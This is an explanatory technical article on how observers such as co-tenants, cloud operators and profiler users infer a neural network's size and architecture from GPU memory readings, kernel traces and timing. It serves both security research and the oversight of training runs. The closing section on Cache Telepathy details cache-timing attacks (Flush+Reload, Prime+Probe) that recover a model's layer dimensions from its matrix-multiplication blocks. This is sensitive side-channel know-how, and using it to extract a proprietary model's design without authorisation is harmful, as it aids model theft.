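# Inferring model size and architecture from GPU memory use and kernel traces

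## What runs on a GPU and who can measure it

A graphics processing unit (GPU) is a chip that carries out thousands of arithmetic operations at once, and most large neural networks run on GPUs in data centres. A running network leaves measurable traces: the memory it occupies, the small programs it launches, how long they take and how much data they move. Security researchers have used such traces, known as side channels, to work out the structure of networks whose code they could not read.

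Companies that build models are interested in what GPU traces reveal because they worry about theft. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi, 2025) describes a network's structure as a blueprint that makes further attacks easier. AI governance researchers want to use the same traces for oversight. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) argues that a government can regulate large training runs only if it can find out when training takes place. Some proposals give the task of detecting training to the operator, the company that runs the data centre and rents GPUs to customers.

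### One request through a small model

A neural network is a series of layers. Each layer turns one list of numbers into another by doing arithmetic with stored numbers called parameters, or weights. During training, the network processes examples, a formula measures its error, and the training program adjusts the parameters to reduce that error. Inference means running the trained network on new input. A model's size usually means its number of parameters, and its architecture means the types, number, order and dimensions of its layers.

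Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model from Meta, is a convenient example because *Look Ma, No Bubbles! Designing a Low-Latency Megakernel for Llama-1B* (Spector, Juravsky and colleagues, 2025) analyzes its execution in detail. It has 1.24 billion parameters, which take up 2.48 GB at two bytes each. It is a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, and has 16 layers of the same design (often called blocks).

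Suppose a user sends a prompt of 32 tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In the first phase, called prefill, the GPU processes all 32 together and stores intermediate results in an area of memory called the KV cache so that it doesn't have to recompute them later. In the decode phase, it then produces the answer one token at a time, and each new token requires another pass through all 16 layers.

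The software divides each pass into kernels, small programs that each do a well-defined piece of work on the GPU. Within a layer, kernels rescale the incoming numbers, multiply them by several weight matrices, combine the current token with earlier ones (the attention step), and then expand and compress the result in a feed-forward part. Spector and colleagues count seven kernel launches per layer, or 112 for the 16 layers. The kernels run in a strict order, and each one reads its inputs from GPU memory and writes its outputs back there. The inputs include weights, which stay the same from request to request, and activations, which the network has computed from the current text.

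A GPU running a language model spends most of its time on general matrix multiplications (GEMMs), which NVIDIA's *Matrix Multiplication Background User's Guide* describes as a fundamental building block of neural networks. *Sangam* (2025), a paper on accelerator hardware, lists eight of them in a typical transformer. One produces the queries, keys and values for attention, two compute the attention, one projects its output, three make up the feed-forward part, and the last turns the final result into a score for every token in the vocabulary. In *PipeWeave*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) measured the 32-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-32B on four GPUs and found that GEMMs took 72.7% of the time in prefill and 65.1% in decode. In *A Systematic Characterization of LLM Inference on GPUs*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2025) found over 93% for the same model on a single GPU with short texts.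 A single GPU spends no time exchanging results with others, and short texts need little attention work.

GEMMs are useful to an observer because their dimensions are largely those of the network. A GEMM multiplies an M × K matrix by a K × N matrix. In a typical layer, K is the number of inputs, N is the number of outputs, and M is the number of tokens being processed at once. M grows with the batch size, which is the number of requests or examples the GPU handles together. NVIDIA also defines a fully connected layer by its batch size and its numbers of inputs and outputs, though frameworks differ in how they map these three quantities to the matrix dimensions.

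Llama-3-8B passes a list of 4,096 numbers from layer to layer. One of its GEMMs uses a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix of weights, which holds 16.8 million numbers and takes up 33.6 MB at two bytes each. An observer who knew how many bytes of weights this kernel had read, that each weight took two bytes, and that the matrix was square could calculate the number of weights and take the square root to recover the width. Duration is a weaker clue because the arithmetic in a GEMM is proportional to M × K × N, where M is the batch size, K the number of inputs and N the number of outputs. Doubling the batch requires as much extra computation as doubling the number of outputs, so an observer cannot distinguish the two from duration alone.

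The number of kernels is a poor guide to the model because it depends heavily on the software. *TaxBreak* (2026), a study of launch overheads, counted 848 launches per token for the same Llama-3.2-1B. *Local Inference of LLMs on Long Contexts* (2026) found 13 kernels per layer in GPT-2 and 17 in GPT-3, although the two OpenAI models share an architecture and differ in scale; in GPT-3, each normalisation step splits into three kernels. The repeating pattern is more useful than the total, since anyone who can see the order of the kernels can count the repeats to get the number of layers. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) reports about 283 launches per token for Qwen-2.5-7B, which has 28 layers of roughly ten kernels each and three more kernels outside the layers, and about 323 for two models with 32 layers.

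Some recent software combines many kernels into one. Spector and colleagues merged the entire forward pass into a single "megakernel" by hand. *MPK* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) automated the conversion, and Cohere (2026), a model developer, has described a full serving system built around a megakernel for decoding. A kernel record from such a system would have one entry where a record from an ordinary system has a hundred or more. The weights still have to move from memory to the processor, so merging the kernels does not eliminate the data traffic.

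A job's memory footprint is the amount of GPU memory it has reserved at a given moment. For Llama-3.2-1B at two bytes per parameter, the footprint is at least the 2.48 GB taken up by the weights. The KV cache and working space add to this, which makes it harder to calculate the parameter count from the footprint. Training also looks different from inference on the hardware, because it follows the forward pass through the layers with a backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change. Rahman and Tajdari put the backward pass at about twice the arithmetic of the forward pass, so a training step needs roughly three times the computation of inference on the same data.

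### Four observers

A co-tenant is another customer whose job shares the same server or GPU, so a customer who rents the whole server has none. A co-tenant is not allowed to read a neighbour's memory or list its kernels and can only time its own program. Those times depend on the neighbour's job because both jobs compete for the same hardware. On the main processor, the two jobs share a cache, a small fast memory for recently used data, and the co-tenant's reads slow down when the neighbour's data has displaced its own. On a GPU that alternates between jobs, the delays around each switch vary with the neighbour's work. Mohammadi and colleagues review successful attacks of both types.

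The customer has a more direct instrument, the profiler, a developer tool that records individual kernels. A customer studying its own job has nothing to infer, but the profiler becomes a side channel when someone uses it on a model they can run but cannot open. *InferNet* (Anwar, Weiss and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attacker with this kind of access, who has an ordinary user account, a sealed program file that contains the model, and NVIDIA's profiler nvprof. NVIDIA has since added a setting that reserves profiling for administrators. Anwar and colleagues report that cloud platforms do not apply it uniformly, and they do not claim that attackers would have this access everywhere.

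The operator has administrator rights on the host machine. In the arrangement that Rahman and Tajdari describe, the customer controls its own programs but not the host operating system, the hardware or the hypervisor (the software that divides a server into virtual machines). NVIDIA's status interfaces, NVML for a single machine and DCGM for whole clusters, let an operator read the condition of each GPU without accessing code or weights. *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (2022) describes such data from a working computing centre, which recorded GPU utilisation, memory used, memory free and temperatures, among other readings, for 3,430 labelled jobs. How much of this data a commercial operator has by default depends on the type of service it sells.

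Finally, someone with a physical probe can measure a chip's power draw or electromagnetic field, which under laboratory conditions can expose even the weights. In the BarraCUDA attack, which Mohammadi and colleagues summarise, researchers placed a probe beside the GPU of a Jetson Nano, a small NVIDIA board, and recorded around 15 million traces over ten days. They already knew the architecture and could choose the inputs. A rack of data-centre GPUs is a much harder target. Computer scientist Adnan Siraj Rakin, who surveyed the field for the blog Computer Architecture Today, judges that no existing side channel can recover the weights of large language models scalably and predictably, whereas attacks on architecture have succeeded in many settings.

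Observers with more privileges do not always get more detailed measurements. A co-tenant with no privileges may time events that last nanoseconds, while an operator with full control of the host may keep only one reading per second.

### Three levels of detail

Routine telemetry is the least detailed level of measurement. Rahman and Tajdari read nine NVML values once a second: GPU utilisation, memory utilisation, memory used, power, temperature, two clock speeds, and the traffic in each direction between the GPU and the rest of the server. Spector and colleagues estimate that a conventional system could run Llama-3.2-1B about 770 times a second on an H100, a data-centre GPU, even with optimistic assumptions about delays. At 112 kernels per pass, that is about 86,000 kernels between one reading and the next. The readings can therefore show memory in use, average load and slow patterns, such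 as a pause between two phases of a job, but not the order or duration of individual kernels.

Records of individual kernels are much finer-grained. In profiles by Anwar and colleagues, one matrix-multiplication kernel averaged 33 microseconds in GoogLeNet, an image classifier, and another averaged 236 microseconds in the language model RoBERTa. A profiler can keep the kernels in order, or it can add up calls and times under each kernel's name, which discards the repeating pattern of the layers. It can also read performance counters, the hardware registers that count events such as bytes read or instructions executed. Rahman and Tajdari cite an overhead of 1,200 to 5,300% for Nsight Compute, the NVIDIA tool for reading these counters, so a profiled job would take 13 to 54 times as long.

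Running a kernel produces smaller events inside the processor that last nanoseconds or microseconds, such as a cache hit or miss, a transfer from memory, or a brief change in power. Spector and colleagues put a single load or store in GPU memory at about 500 nanoseconds. These events matter because a matrix multiplication works through its matrices block by block, and the timing of the blocks depends on the matrix dimensions. A kernel's name usually doesn't specify those dimensions. As *FlashInfer-Bench* (2026) notes, most language models share a small set of kernels, such as GEMM, attention and sampling, so the same list of kernel types fits many designs.

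### Four questions about a job

Papers use "architecture extraction" to mean different things. Anwar and colleagues use it to mean picking the correct model from a list, while Mohammadi and colleagues use it to mean recovering a network's internal structure, including the number and types of layers and the number of neurons in each. Estimating a model's size and recognising that a job is training are separate tasks. The table lists the possible questions for a server answering requests with Qwen2.5-32B, using the specifications that Wang and colleagues give.

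| Question | Form of the answer | Correct answer here |
|---|---|---|
| Is this training or inference? | One of two labels | Inference |
| Which known model is it? | One name from a list | Qwen2.5-32B |
| How large is it? | One number | About 32 billion parameters |
| What are the dimensions of the design? | Many numbers | 64 layers, width 5,120, 40 query heads, 8 key/value heads, and the size of every weight matrix |

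Some of these answers can be derived from others. The name of a public model leads to its size and dimensions, because its developer has published them, and the parameter count can be calculated from a complete set of dimensions. But a model's size does not determine its design. Wang and colleagues also tested Qwen3-30B-A3B, which at 30.5 billion parameters is almost as large as Qwen2.5-32B but has 48 layers of width 2,048. In this mixture-of-experts model, a layer contains 128 alternative sub-networks and sends each token through only eight of them, so about 3.3 billion parameters are active at a time. The two models' weights occupy nearly the same amount of memory, but someone measuring computation per token could mistake Qwen3-30B-A3B for a model a tenth of the size. Knowing whether a workload is training or inference does not reveal the model's size or design.

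### A list of 90 models and a job that is not on it

The highest accuracies in this field come from closed-set identification, in which the correct answer is always on a list the observer drew up in advance. Anwar and colleagues compiled a list of 90 models, ran each repeatedly under the profiler, and trained a classifier to match profiles to names. The classifier reached 100% accuracy. The earlier studies in their comparison used lists of 5 to 20 models. These scores are hard to compare because a random guess is right one time in five on the shortest list and one time in 90 on the longest.

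If a company designs a new transformer with an unusual number of layers and runs it on the same GPU, all 90 of the classifier's possible outputs are wrong. *Physical Layer-Based Device Fingerprinting for Wireless Security* (2025), a survey of the neighbouring field of identifying radio devices by their signals, explains that a closed-set classifier assigns an unknown device to the known one with the closest features. In the GPU case, the output might be the name of another transformer, which would be right about the broad family but could be wrong about the size and every dimension. The 100% score doesn't reflect this problem, because Anwar and colleagues divided their profiles so that every architecture appeared in both the training and the test data. The score measures how well the classifier recognises another run of a model it has already processed.

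One remedy is to let the classifier answer "unknown" when its confidence is low. Shuvo, Ashik and Hossain (2026) tried this on a different signal in *FLINT*. They recorded the unencrypted scheduling messages of a 5G network while devices trained models and sent updates over it, then sorted the recordings into three families of architecture. Their classifier reached an F1 score of 0.93 on known families, where 1 would mean no errors. They then set a confidence threshold that kept about 90% of the known cases and added unfamiliar models and unrelated traffic. Despite its accuracy on known families, the classifier assigned 88.9% of these additions to one of the three. The result may not carry over to GPU telemetry, and a better rejection method might do well on either signal.

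A good list may be all an observer needs when a customer rents a GPU to serve an open model. Rakin points out that most practical applications use some version of an existing model, such as GPT or Llama, and Anwar and colleagues add that many developers adapt a public model instead of designing their own. The list fails when a developer trains a new, unpublished design, and rules on large training runs are mainly about such developers.

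Recovering an unknown design is also a much larger problem than picking a known model from a list. A ten-layer network with 100 possible widths for each layer has 10^20 possible designs. A method for recovering designs needs a separate test on networks that were not used to develop it, with an error figure for each recovered dimension.

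## Estimating model size from memory in use

Suppose NVIDIA's status interface shows that 112 GB of memory is in use on one H200, a data-centre GPU with 141 GB. The operator wants to know how many parameters the model has but knows nothing else about the job.

### Bytes per parameter

Software that assigns models to GPUs often estimates a model's memory needs from its parameter count. *EffGen* (2026), a framework for building agents from small language models, multiplies the number of parameters by the bytes per parameter, then by an overhead factor that leaves a safety margin. Conversely, an observer can estimate the number of parameters by dividing the memory reading by the bytes per parameter.

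For inference, a parameter takes two bytes in a 16-bit format, one byte in an 8-bit format and half a byte in a 4-bit format. Converting weights to the shorter formats, called quantisation, lets developers fit larger models into the same memory but makes the models somewhat less accurate.

Training needs more memory because the software also stores what it uses to update each parameter. The usual update procedure, or optimiser, is Adam, which keeps running averages of each parameter's gradient (the slope of the error with respect to that parameter) and of the gradient squared. Ordinary mixed-precision training does most of its arithmetic in 16 bits but applies the updates to a 32-bit master copy of the weights, because small updates would otherwise be lost to rounding.

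| Stored for each parameter in training | Bytes |
|---|---|
| 16-bit weight | 2 |
| 16-bit gradient | 2 |
| 32-bit master copy of the weight | 4 |
| Adam's average of the gradient | 4 |
| Adam's average of the squared gradient | 4 |
| Total | 16 |

The total varies between set-ups. Software that keeps gradients in 32 bits needs 18 bytes, and optimisers simpler than Adam need fewer than 16.

If weights and training state took up all 112 GB, a model in training would have 7 billion parameters. A model in inference would have 56 billion at 16 bits, 112 billion at 8 bits or 224 billion at 4 bits. The largest estimate is 32 times the smallest, and whether the job is training or inference changes the estimate by a factor of at least eight. Rahman and Tajdari use memory as one of nine readings to determine whether a job is training.

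### Activations and the KV cache

The rest of the memory mostly holds intermediate results. In training, the GPU has to keep each layer's activations until the backward pass reaches that layer, so the memory they take up grows with the number of tokens in the batch (batch size times sequence length). Each layer of Llama-3-8B outputs 4,096 numbers per token, which take up 8,192 bytes at two bytes each. A batch of eight texts with 2,048 tokens each has 16,384 tokens, so keeping these outputs takes 134 MB per layer and 4.3 GB across the model's 32 layers. The real total is several times larger because each layer also produces queries, keys, values and wider feed-forward activations. Customers can reduce this memory use by discarding activations and computing them again when the backward pass needs them.

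Activations can take up far more memory than everything else. In *GPU Memory and Utilization Estimation for Training-Aware Resource Management*, Yousefzadeh-Asl-Miandoab, Karimzadeh and colleagues (2026) trained synthetic networks for one minute each on a 40 GB GPU and recorded their memory use. None of the image networks had more than 329 million parameters, or 5.3 GB at 16 bytes each, yet some filled almost the whole GPU. Dividing their memory use by 16 bytes would give about 2.5 billion parameters. This method also overestimates the size of tiny networks, because software libraries take up memory too. The smallest network in the dataset had 27 parameters, and no job in its group used less than 1,443 MB, enough for 90 million parameters at 16 bytes each.

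Inference has no backward pass, so the GPU can reuse the space for activations as soon as the next layer has read them. The KV cache lasts longer, since the model needs it until the answer is complete. Its size for each token of text is:

KV cache bytes per token = 2 × layers × key/value heads × head dimension × bytes per number

The 2 is there because the cache holds both a key and a value. Qwen2.5-32B has 64 layers, 8 key/value heads and a head dimension of 128, so its cache takes 262,144 bytes per token at two bytes per number. A request with 32,768 tokens needs 8.6 GB. *Scalable Joint Resource Allocation for SLO-Constrained LLM Inference in Heterogeneous GPU Clouds* (2026) uses figures of 31 to 305 KB per token for six Llama 3 models whose weights range from 2 GB to 140 GB. *vAttention* (2024), a paper on managing this memory, gives an example in which one request of 200,000 tokens to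 Yi-34B needs about 200 MB for keys and another 200 MB for values in each of 60 layers, or 24 GB on each GPU that serves it.

The 112 GB could therefore belong to Qwen2.5-32B, with about 64 GB of 16-bit weights and 48 GB of cache. That cache would hold roughly 183,000 tokens, or 45 conversations of 4,000 tokens each. A model held entirely on this GPU at 16 bits has at most 56 billion parameters and could have far fewer.

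On some servers, weights take up most of the memory in use, so the model's size is close to the ceiling. *gKSM* (2026), a paper on removing duplicate data from GPU memory, analyses public records from Alibaba Cloud's serverless inference service. Most model instances had little work most of the time, and the KV cache and activations took up less than 25% of the memory in use. On such a server, weights would take up at least 84 of the 112 GB, so a 16-bit model would have between 42 and 56 billion parameters. This estimate only works if the software allocates memory as it needs it.

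### When a change in memory reveals the batch size

Memory in use is roughly a fixed amount plus the batch size times the memory per example. The fixed amount includes the weights, any training state and the libraries. It cancels out when an observer subtracts one reading from another, so the change in memory equals the change in batch size times the memory per example.

An observer who knows the model can estimate how many tokens were added to the cache from a rise in memory use. If Qwen2.5-32B is running on software that allocates its cache on demand, a rise of 8.6 GB means the cache holds about 32,768 more tokens. Those tokens could belong to one long request or to sixteen requests of 2,048 tokens each, so the observer also needs to know the typical request length to estimate the batch size.

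In training, the batch size and sequence length usually stay constant, so the memory reading stays flat until the customer restarts the job with other settings. Suppose a job uses 72 GB with a batch of 8 and 112 GB with a batch of 16. Each example then takes 5 GB, and the fixed part is 32 GB, enough for at most 2 billion parameters at 16 bytes each. An operator who doesn't know the two batch sizes has two readings and four unknowns, and can't solve for the batch size or the model size.

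### Software that reserves memory in advance

Many programs reserve a fixed share of the GPU's memory when they start and divide it up internally. JAX, Google's machine learning library, reserves 75% of total GPU memory at its first operation, and TensorFlow also reserves memory by default, according to the JAX documentation page *GPU memory allocation*. Customers can change the share or turn the reservation off.

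vLLM, a widely used open-source engine for serving language models, reserves memory because it can't know how long the answers will be. In the current documentation of vLLM, the default share is 100% on NVIDIA and AMD GPUs, where the engine measures how much memory is free before it sizes the KV cache, and 92% where that method is unavailable. An earlier release of vLLM used 90%. Red Hat's *vLLM server arguments*, a guide to the company's own distribution, also gives 90% as the default and explains that the share covers weights, activations and KV cache together.

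| Software and setting | Share of memory | Reading on a 141 GB GPU |
|---|---|---|
| JAX, default | 75% | 106 GB |
| vLLM, set by the customer to 0.8 | 80% | 113 GB |
| vLLM, earlier default | 90% | 127 GB |
| vLLM, current default without free-memory sizing | 92% | 130 GB |
| vLLM, current default on NVIDIA and AMD GPUs | 100% | Close to 141 GB |

The 112 GB reading is within a gigabyte of the 80% setting, which is also the example value in Red Hat's guide. The reading may reflect a value the customer set in a configuration file, in which case the model could be any size that fits.

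Under some reservation policies, total memory use still depends on the size of the weights. AWS's *determine_available_memory design* describes how vLLM runs on Trainium, Amazon's own AI chip. By default, the KV cache gets the memory left over after the weights are loaded, up to 30% of the memory budget. With a budget of 100 GB, a model with 40 GB of weights would use about 70 GB, and one with 60 GB of weights would use about 90 GB. An observer who knew the policy could subtract 30 GB to estimate the size of the weights, unless they took up more than 70 GB, in which case the total would reach the budget regardless of their exact size.

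Programs that don't reserve a fixed share still hold more memory than they need. PyTorch, the most common framework for training, requests memory from the GPU in large segments and cuts them into blocks for individual arrays. When the program frees an array, PyTorch keeps the block for later use, so the operator's reading stays high. *xMem* (Shi, Pezaros and Elkhatib, 2025) shows that the same arrays can need a peak of 118 MB or 196 MB depending only on when the program frees one of them. Moving the line of a training script that clears old gradients also changes how much memory the script uses. When Yousefzadeh-Asl-Miandoab and colleagues enlarged their simplest networks, memory use rose in steps, so some larger models gave the same reading as smaller ones.

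Offloading makes a job look smaller. *Tiered KV Cache Offloading in vLLM* (Ozeri, Harnik and colleagues, 2026) describes how the engine can keep older cache data in the server's main memory, on disk or on other machines. In training, a customer can move Adam's averages and the master weights to main memory. That leaves 4 of the 16 bytes per parameter on the GPU, so 112 GB can fit a 28-billion-parameter model. *Beyond Human-Level Accuracy* (2019) describes a case in which TensorFlow automatically began moving data to main memory once it had filled 80% of a 12 GB GPU, and stopped counting that data in the footprint. The operator can also see these transfers as traffic between the GPU and the rest of the server.

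### What the loading phase may still show

A serving engine has to load the weights before it can calculate how much memory is left for the cache. vLLM's current default first reserves a range of addresses, which uses no physical memory, and assigns physical memory to the cache only after a warm-up run. Until then, the measured memory use consists of weights, working buffers and library overhead.

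For Qwen2.5-32B at 16 bits, an operator who reads memory use once per second should therefore see it climb to somewhat more than 64 GB, stay near that level during the warm-up and then jump to almost the full 141 GB. Loading 64 GB at, say, 5 GB per second takes about 13 seconds, enough for a dozen readings. This sequence is inferred from the documentation. The level before the jump would not identify the number format, but it would give a much better estimate of the size of the weights than any reading taken after the jump.

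With JAX's default settings, reported memory use jumps to 106 GB at the first operation, and loading weights afterwards doesn't change it. Traffic into the GPU during loading might still show roughly how many bytes were transferred. Researchers have also identified particular language models by how they load, but did not estimate their size.

### Models split over several GPUs

A 70-billion-parameter model at 16 bits has 140 GB of weights, which would leave almost no room on an H200 for anything else. Customers usually split such a model over several GPUs, with each GPU holding a slice of every layer or a group of whole layers. The largest models must be split. Kimi K3, for example, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026). At half a byte per parameter, its weights take up 1.4 TB, more than nine H200s can hold.

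Because a model can be split across GPUs, an operator has to know which GPUs are working together to estimate its size. If eight GPUs each show 112 GB, they might hold one 16-bit model with up to 448 billion parameters, or eight copies of a model with up to 56 billion. They could also be training a 56-billion-parameter model, with the 16 bytes per parameter divided among them so that each GPU holds 2. Each GPU would then show the same memory use as one serving a 56-billion-parameter model at 16 bits.

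Traffic between the GPUs helps distinguish a model split across them from independent copies that serve different users. GPUs that each hold a slice of every layer must exchange results at every layer, while independent copies don't need to exchange any.

### Time per token as a second equation

To generate a token, a GPU has to read the weights it uses from memory, and its memory bandwidth limits how fast it can do so:

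time per token ≥ bytes of weights read ÷ memory bandwidth

*WattGPU* (Fadel Argerich, Fürst and Patiño-Martínez, 2026) lists the bandwidth of an H200 as 4.8 TB per second, so reading 112 GB takes at least 23 milliseconds. If the service produces a token every 10 milliseconds for a single user, it reads at most 48 GB per token, and the operator can conclude that most of the 112 GB is not weights that the model reads for every token. NVML doesn't report time per token, but any user of the service can measure it as the answer arrives. The limit applies to each pass through the network, so it doesn't hold for each token under speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large one checks them all in one pass.

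Fadel Argerich and colleagues tested this formula on 42 models with up to 27 billion parameters and eight types of GPU, as a baseline for their own prediction model. When requests arrived at random, as they do on a live server, the formula had a median error of 29.6%, but its predictions correlated almost perfectly with the measured times (0.991). It leaves out attention, kernel launches and scheduling, which all add time, but an observer who first measured a few known models on the same GPU could probably correct for much of this. With large batches processed offline, the error was 80.2% and the correlation only 0.545. The tests left out quantised models, models split over several GPUs and mixture-of-experts models, so they don't cover much of how companies run large models today.

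The KV cache also complicates the second equation, because the GPU reads the cache of every active request along with the weights. In the example with 64 GB of weights and 48 GB of cache, a pass on a fully busy server reads all 112 GB and takes at least 23 milliseconds, the same as for a model with 112 GB of weights. On a nearly idle server, the pass reads little more than the weights, and the minimum falls to 13 milliseconds. The shortest recorded times are therefore the most useful for estimating the size of the weights.

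In a mixture-of-experts model, memory use depends on the total number of parameters, while time per token depends on the number used for each token. The weights of Qwen3-30B-A3B take up 61 GB at 16 bits, but a single token uses only about 6.6 GB of them. Reading that much takes at least 1.4 milliseconds on an H200, compared with 13 milliseconds for the similarly sized Qwen2.5-32B. A large memory footprint with a short time per token is therefore a sign of this design. Kimi K3 is a more extreme example, with 16 of 896 experts active per token.

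The sign is clearest when the server handles one request at a time, because different tokens in a batch use different experts. If each token picked 8 of Qwen3-30B-A3B's 128 experts at random, a batch of 32 tokens would use about 87% of the experts in each layer, and the GPU would read most of the model on every pass.

Both equations measure bytes, so even together they can't distinguish 56 billion parameters at 16 bits from 224 billion at 4 bits. The time the model takes to read a long prompt can help, because reading takes about two arithmetic operations per active parameter for each token, whatever the format. At the H200's listed peak of 835 trillion 16-bit operations per second, a prompt of 10,000 tokens takes at least 1.3 seconds with 56 billion parameters and 5.4 seconds with 224 billion. But GPUs can do arithmetic faster in shorter formats, so the gap narrows if the customer calculates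 in the shorter format as well as storing the parameters in it.

### Predicting memory from a known model

Engineers have worked hard on the forward problem of predicting how much memory a given job will need, because jobs that run out of memory crash. According to figures from Microsoft and Meta cited by Shi and colleagues, these crashes account for 9% of training failures on the companies' production clusters.

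The xMem tool runs the customer's training script for three steps on a CPU and records each time it allocates or frees memory. It then adjusts the timing to match a GPU, where, for example, gradients stay in memory until the script clears them. Finally, it replays the sequence through a simulation of PyTorch's allocator and the GPU's own, and takes the peak memory use as its estimate. This takes 26 seconds on average and doesn't use the GPU.

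Shi and colleagues compared the estimates with NVML readings taken every millisecond, in 5,209 runs with 25 models. The median error was about 3% for image networks and 4% for transformers. On three larger models with up to 4 billion parameters, it was between 1% and 9%, while an older method, which analyses the model without running it, was off by 37% to 52%.

Even a small error in xMem's estimate can crash a job. The researchers reran jobs with memory capped at the estimate, and for 7 of the 22 models in their main experiment, xMem failed the overall check in more than a fifth of runs even though its median error stayed below 10%. The tool handles only training on a single GPU. Yousefzadeh-Asl-Miandoab and colleagues also object that memory may peak after the first few steps, for instance when a job accumulates gradients over several batches. Shi and colleagues reply in effect that memory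 settles by the second or third step, and their results support this for the jobs they tested.

Yousefzadeh-Asl-Miandoab and colleagues did not test xMem themselves. They compared three other estimators of training memory, including one of their own, GPUMemNet.

| Estimator | Method | Accuracy | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horus | A formula based on the model's statistics | Too high for simple networks | Too high for some real models and too low for others |
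| FakeTensor | A PyTorch tool that traces array sizes without allocating memory | Median error of 1.16 GB over 2,030 runs with image models; above 6.8 GB in 1% of them | Usually too low; no estimate for many transformers |
| GPUMemNet | A classifier trained on synthetic networks | Correct 8 GB range for 81 to 88% of image networks and transformers | Largest error on GPT-2; no estimate for a recommendation model |

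An 8 GB range is coarse on a 40 GB GPU, whose memory spans only about five such ranges. GPUMemNet did badly on GPT-2 because that model contains a type of layer missing from the training data, so even predicting memory use from a model's architecture becomes harder when the architecture is unfamiliar. The team's predictions of utilisation were less accurate. For transformers, their classifier chose the correct range of memory-bandwidth use, out of three, only 62% of the time.

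Memory use is easier to predict for inference with image networks. *CARB* (2026) estimated it from the architecture alone with an R² of 0.996, where 1 would be a perfect fit, and adding live GPU readings barely improved the estimate. Memory use also matched across the two GPU types tested, but Yousefzadeh-Asl-Miandoab and colleagues, citing earlier work on training, warn that the same job can use markedly different amounts of memory on different GPUs.

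### Working back from a reading to a model

All of these estimators use information that an operator lacks. xMem estimates memory use from the training script, which includes the batch size, optimiser and number format. The operator has only the memory figure, which many combinations of model and settings could produce. *Beyond Human-Level Accuracy* found that memory use grows roughly in proportion to model size for large models, but only when the batch size is fixed. The growth is also steeper for speech and image models than for language models, so an operator would need to know the type of model and the batch size to estimate model size from memory use.

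A small percentage error in total memory can also become a larger one in the estimated parameter count. Take an image network with 5.3 GB of weights and training state on a GPU with 40.4 GB in use. Suppose the observer knows everything about the job except the parameter count and can predict total memory to within 4%, as xMem typically can. An error of 4% in the total is 1.6 GB, or about 30% of the 5.3 GB that depends on the parameter count. For a 16-bit language model on a lightly loaded server, where weights take up most of the memory in use, the same 4% would produce an error of about 5% in the parameter count.

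An observer with a list of candidate models could run each one through an estimator and keep those whose estimated memory use matches the reading. This is again closed-set identification, and the observer must assume a batch size and software settings for every candidate.

A brief literature search found no experiment in which researchers recovered an unknown job's parameter count from a memory reading. The closest work it found is *DeepPeep* (2020), which uses memory footprint to infer the design of compact image networks. In networks such as SqueezeNet and DenseNet, layers connect to several others, so the GPU must keep more activations than in networks such as AlexNet and VGGNet, where each layer connects only to its neighbours. This makes the footprint larger, and how fast it grows with batch size depends on the ratio of activations to parameters. An attacker who measures the footprint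 at several batch sizes can use this pattern to infer how the layers connect, which narrows down the design but does not give the number of parameters.

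## Cache Telepathy: layer dimensions from processor cache timing

A memory reading is a single total that many designs could produce. In *Cache Telepathy*, Yan, Fletcher and Torrellas (2020) recovered the dimensions of individual layers from a much finer signal, the timing of a processor's cache. They studied CPUs instead of GPUs because many cloud services at the time used CPUs for inference. In their scenario, the observer's program runs on the same chip as a network that outsiders can query but not inspect. The observer knows which software library does the matrix arithmetic but not the network's design.

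### Timing a shared cache

Each CPU core has its own small caches, and all the cores share a larger one, the last-level cache. A program on one core can time its own reads to work out what a program on another core has loaded into this shared cache or displaced from it.

Yan and colleagues used two established techniques. The first, Flush+Reload, works when both programs share one copy of the library's code in memory. The observer removes a piece of that code from the cache, waits briefly and reads it again. A fast read means the neighbour ran that code in the meantime, which brought it back into the cache. Most cloud providers have turned off this kind of memory sharing.

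Prime+Probe needs no shared memory. The observer fills a small part of the cache with its own data, waits, and reads the data back. A slow read means the neighbour has displaced some of that data. This signal is noisier, so the researchers discarded bursts that were too short or too irregularly spaced to come from the library.

With either technique, each measurement shows only whether the neighbour used a particular function in the last 2,000 clock cycles. At 3 GHz, that is 1.5 million measurements per second, compared with one per second in routine telemetry.

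### Counting blocks in a matrix multiplication

Large matrices don't fit in a cache, so libraries cut a GEMM into blocks and finish with one block before fetching the next. On the test machine, the open-source library OpenBLAS used blocks of 512 along M, 256 along K and 16,384 along N, the three dimensions of a GEMM. The number of passes through each loop is the dimension divided by the block size, rounded up:

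block size × (passes − 1) < dimension ≤ block size × passes

Three passes along M therefore mean that M is between 1,025 and 1,536. Blocks of 16,384 are too large to narrow N down much, but OpenBLAS also copies the second matrix in strips of 24 columns, so counting the strips gives N to within 24.

The observer can tell the loops apart because OpenBLAS uses one function to copy blocks of the first matrix and another to copy strips of the second. In one published trace, the neighbour copied a block of the first matrix, 11 strips of the second, then two more blocks of the first, which makes three passes along M and 11 strips along N. If N is no larger than 16,384, the pattern repeats once for each pass along K.

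Timing can narrow the range further. OpenBLAS divides what is left at the end of a dimension equally between the last two passes, which are therefore shorter than the others. Assuming that time is proportional to block size, the observer can estimate M as follows:

M ≈ 512 × (passes − 2) + 2 × 512 × (time of a short pass ÷ time of a full pass)

The same refinement works for K. It fails when a dimension is no more than twice the block size, and the observer then gets only a range of possible values.

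### From loop counts to a layer's size

The test networks were image classifiers made mostly of convolutional layers, which slide small filters across an image. Software commonly turns this operation into a GEMM. In that GEMM, N is the number of filters, and M is the number of positions in the output image. K is the number of values a filter reads at one position, which equals the number of input channels times the filter's width and height. The number of input channels is usually the number of filters in the previous layer.

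Suppose the published trace came from such a layer, the pattern repeated nine times, and the previous layer had 256 filters.

| Count | Range for the dimension | Value that fits a typical network |
|---|---|---|
| 11 strips of 24 | N from 241 to 264 | 256 filters, the only multiple of 64 in the range |
| 9 passes of 256 | K from 2,049 to 2,304 | 2,304, or 256 channels × 3 × 3 |
| 3 passes of 512 | M from 1,025 to 1,536 | A square image 33 to 39 positions wide |

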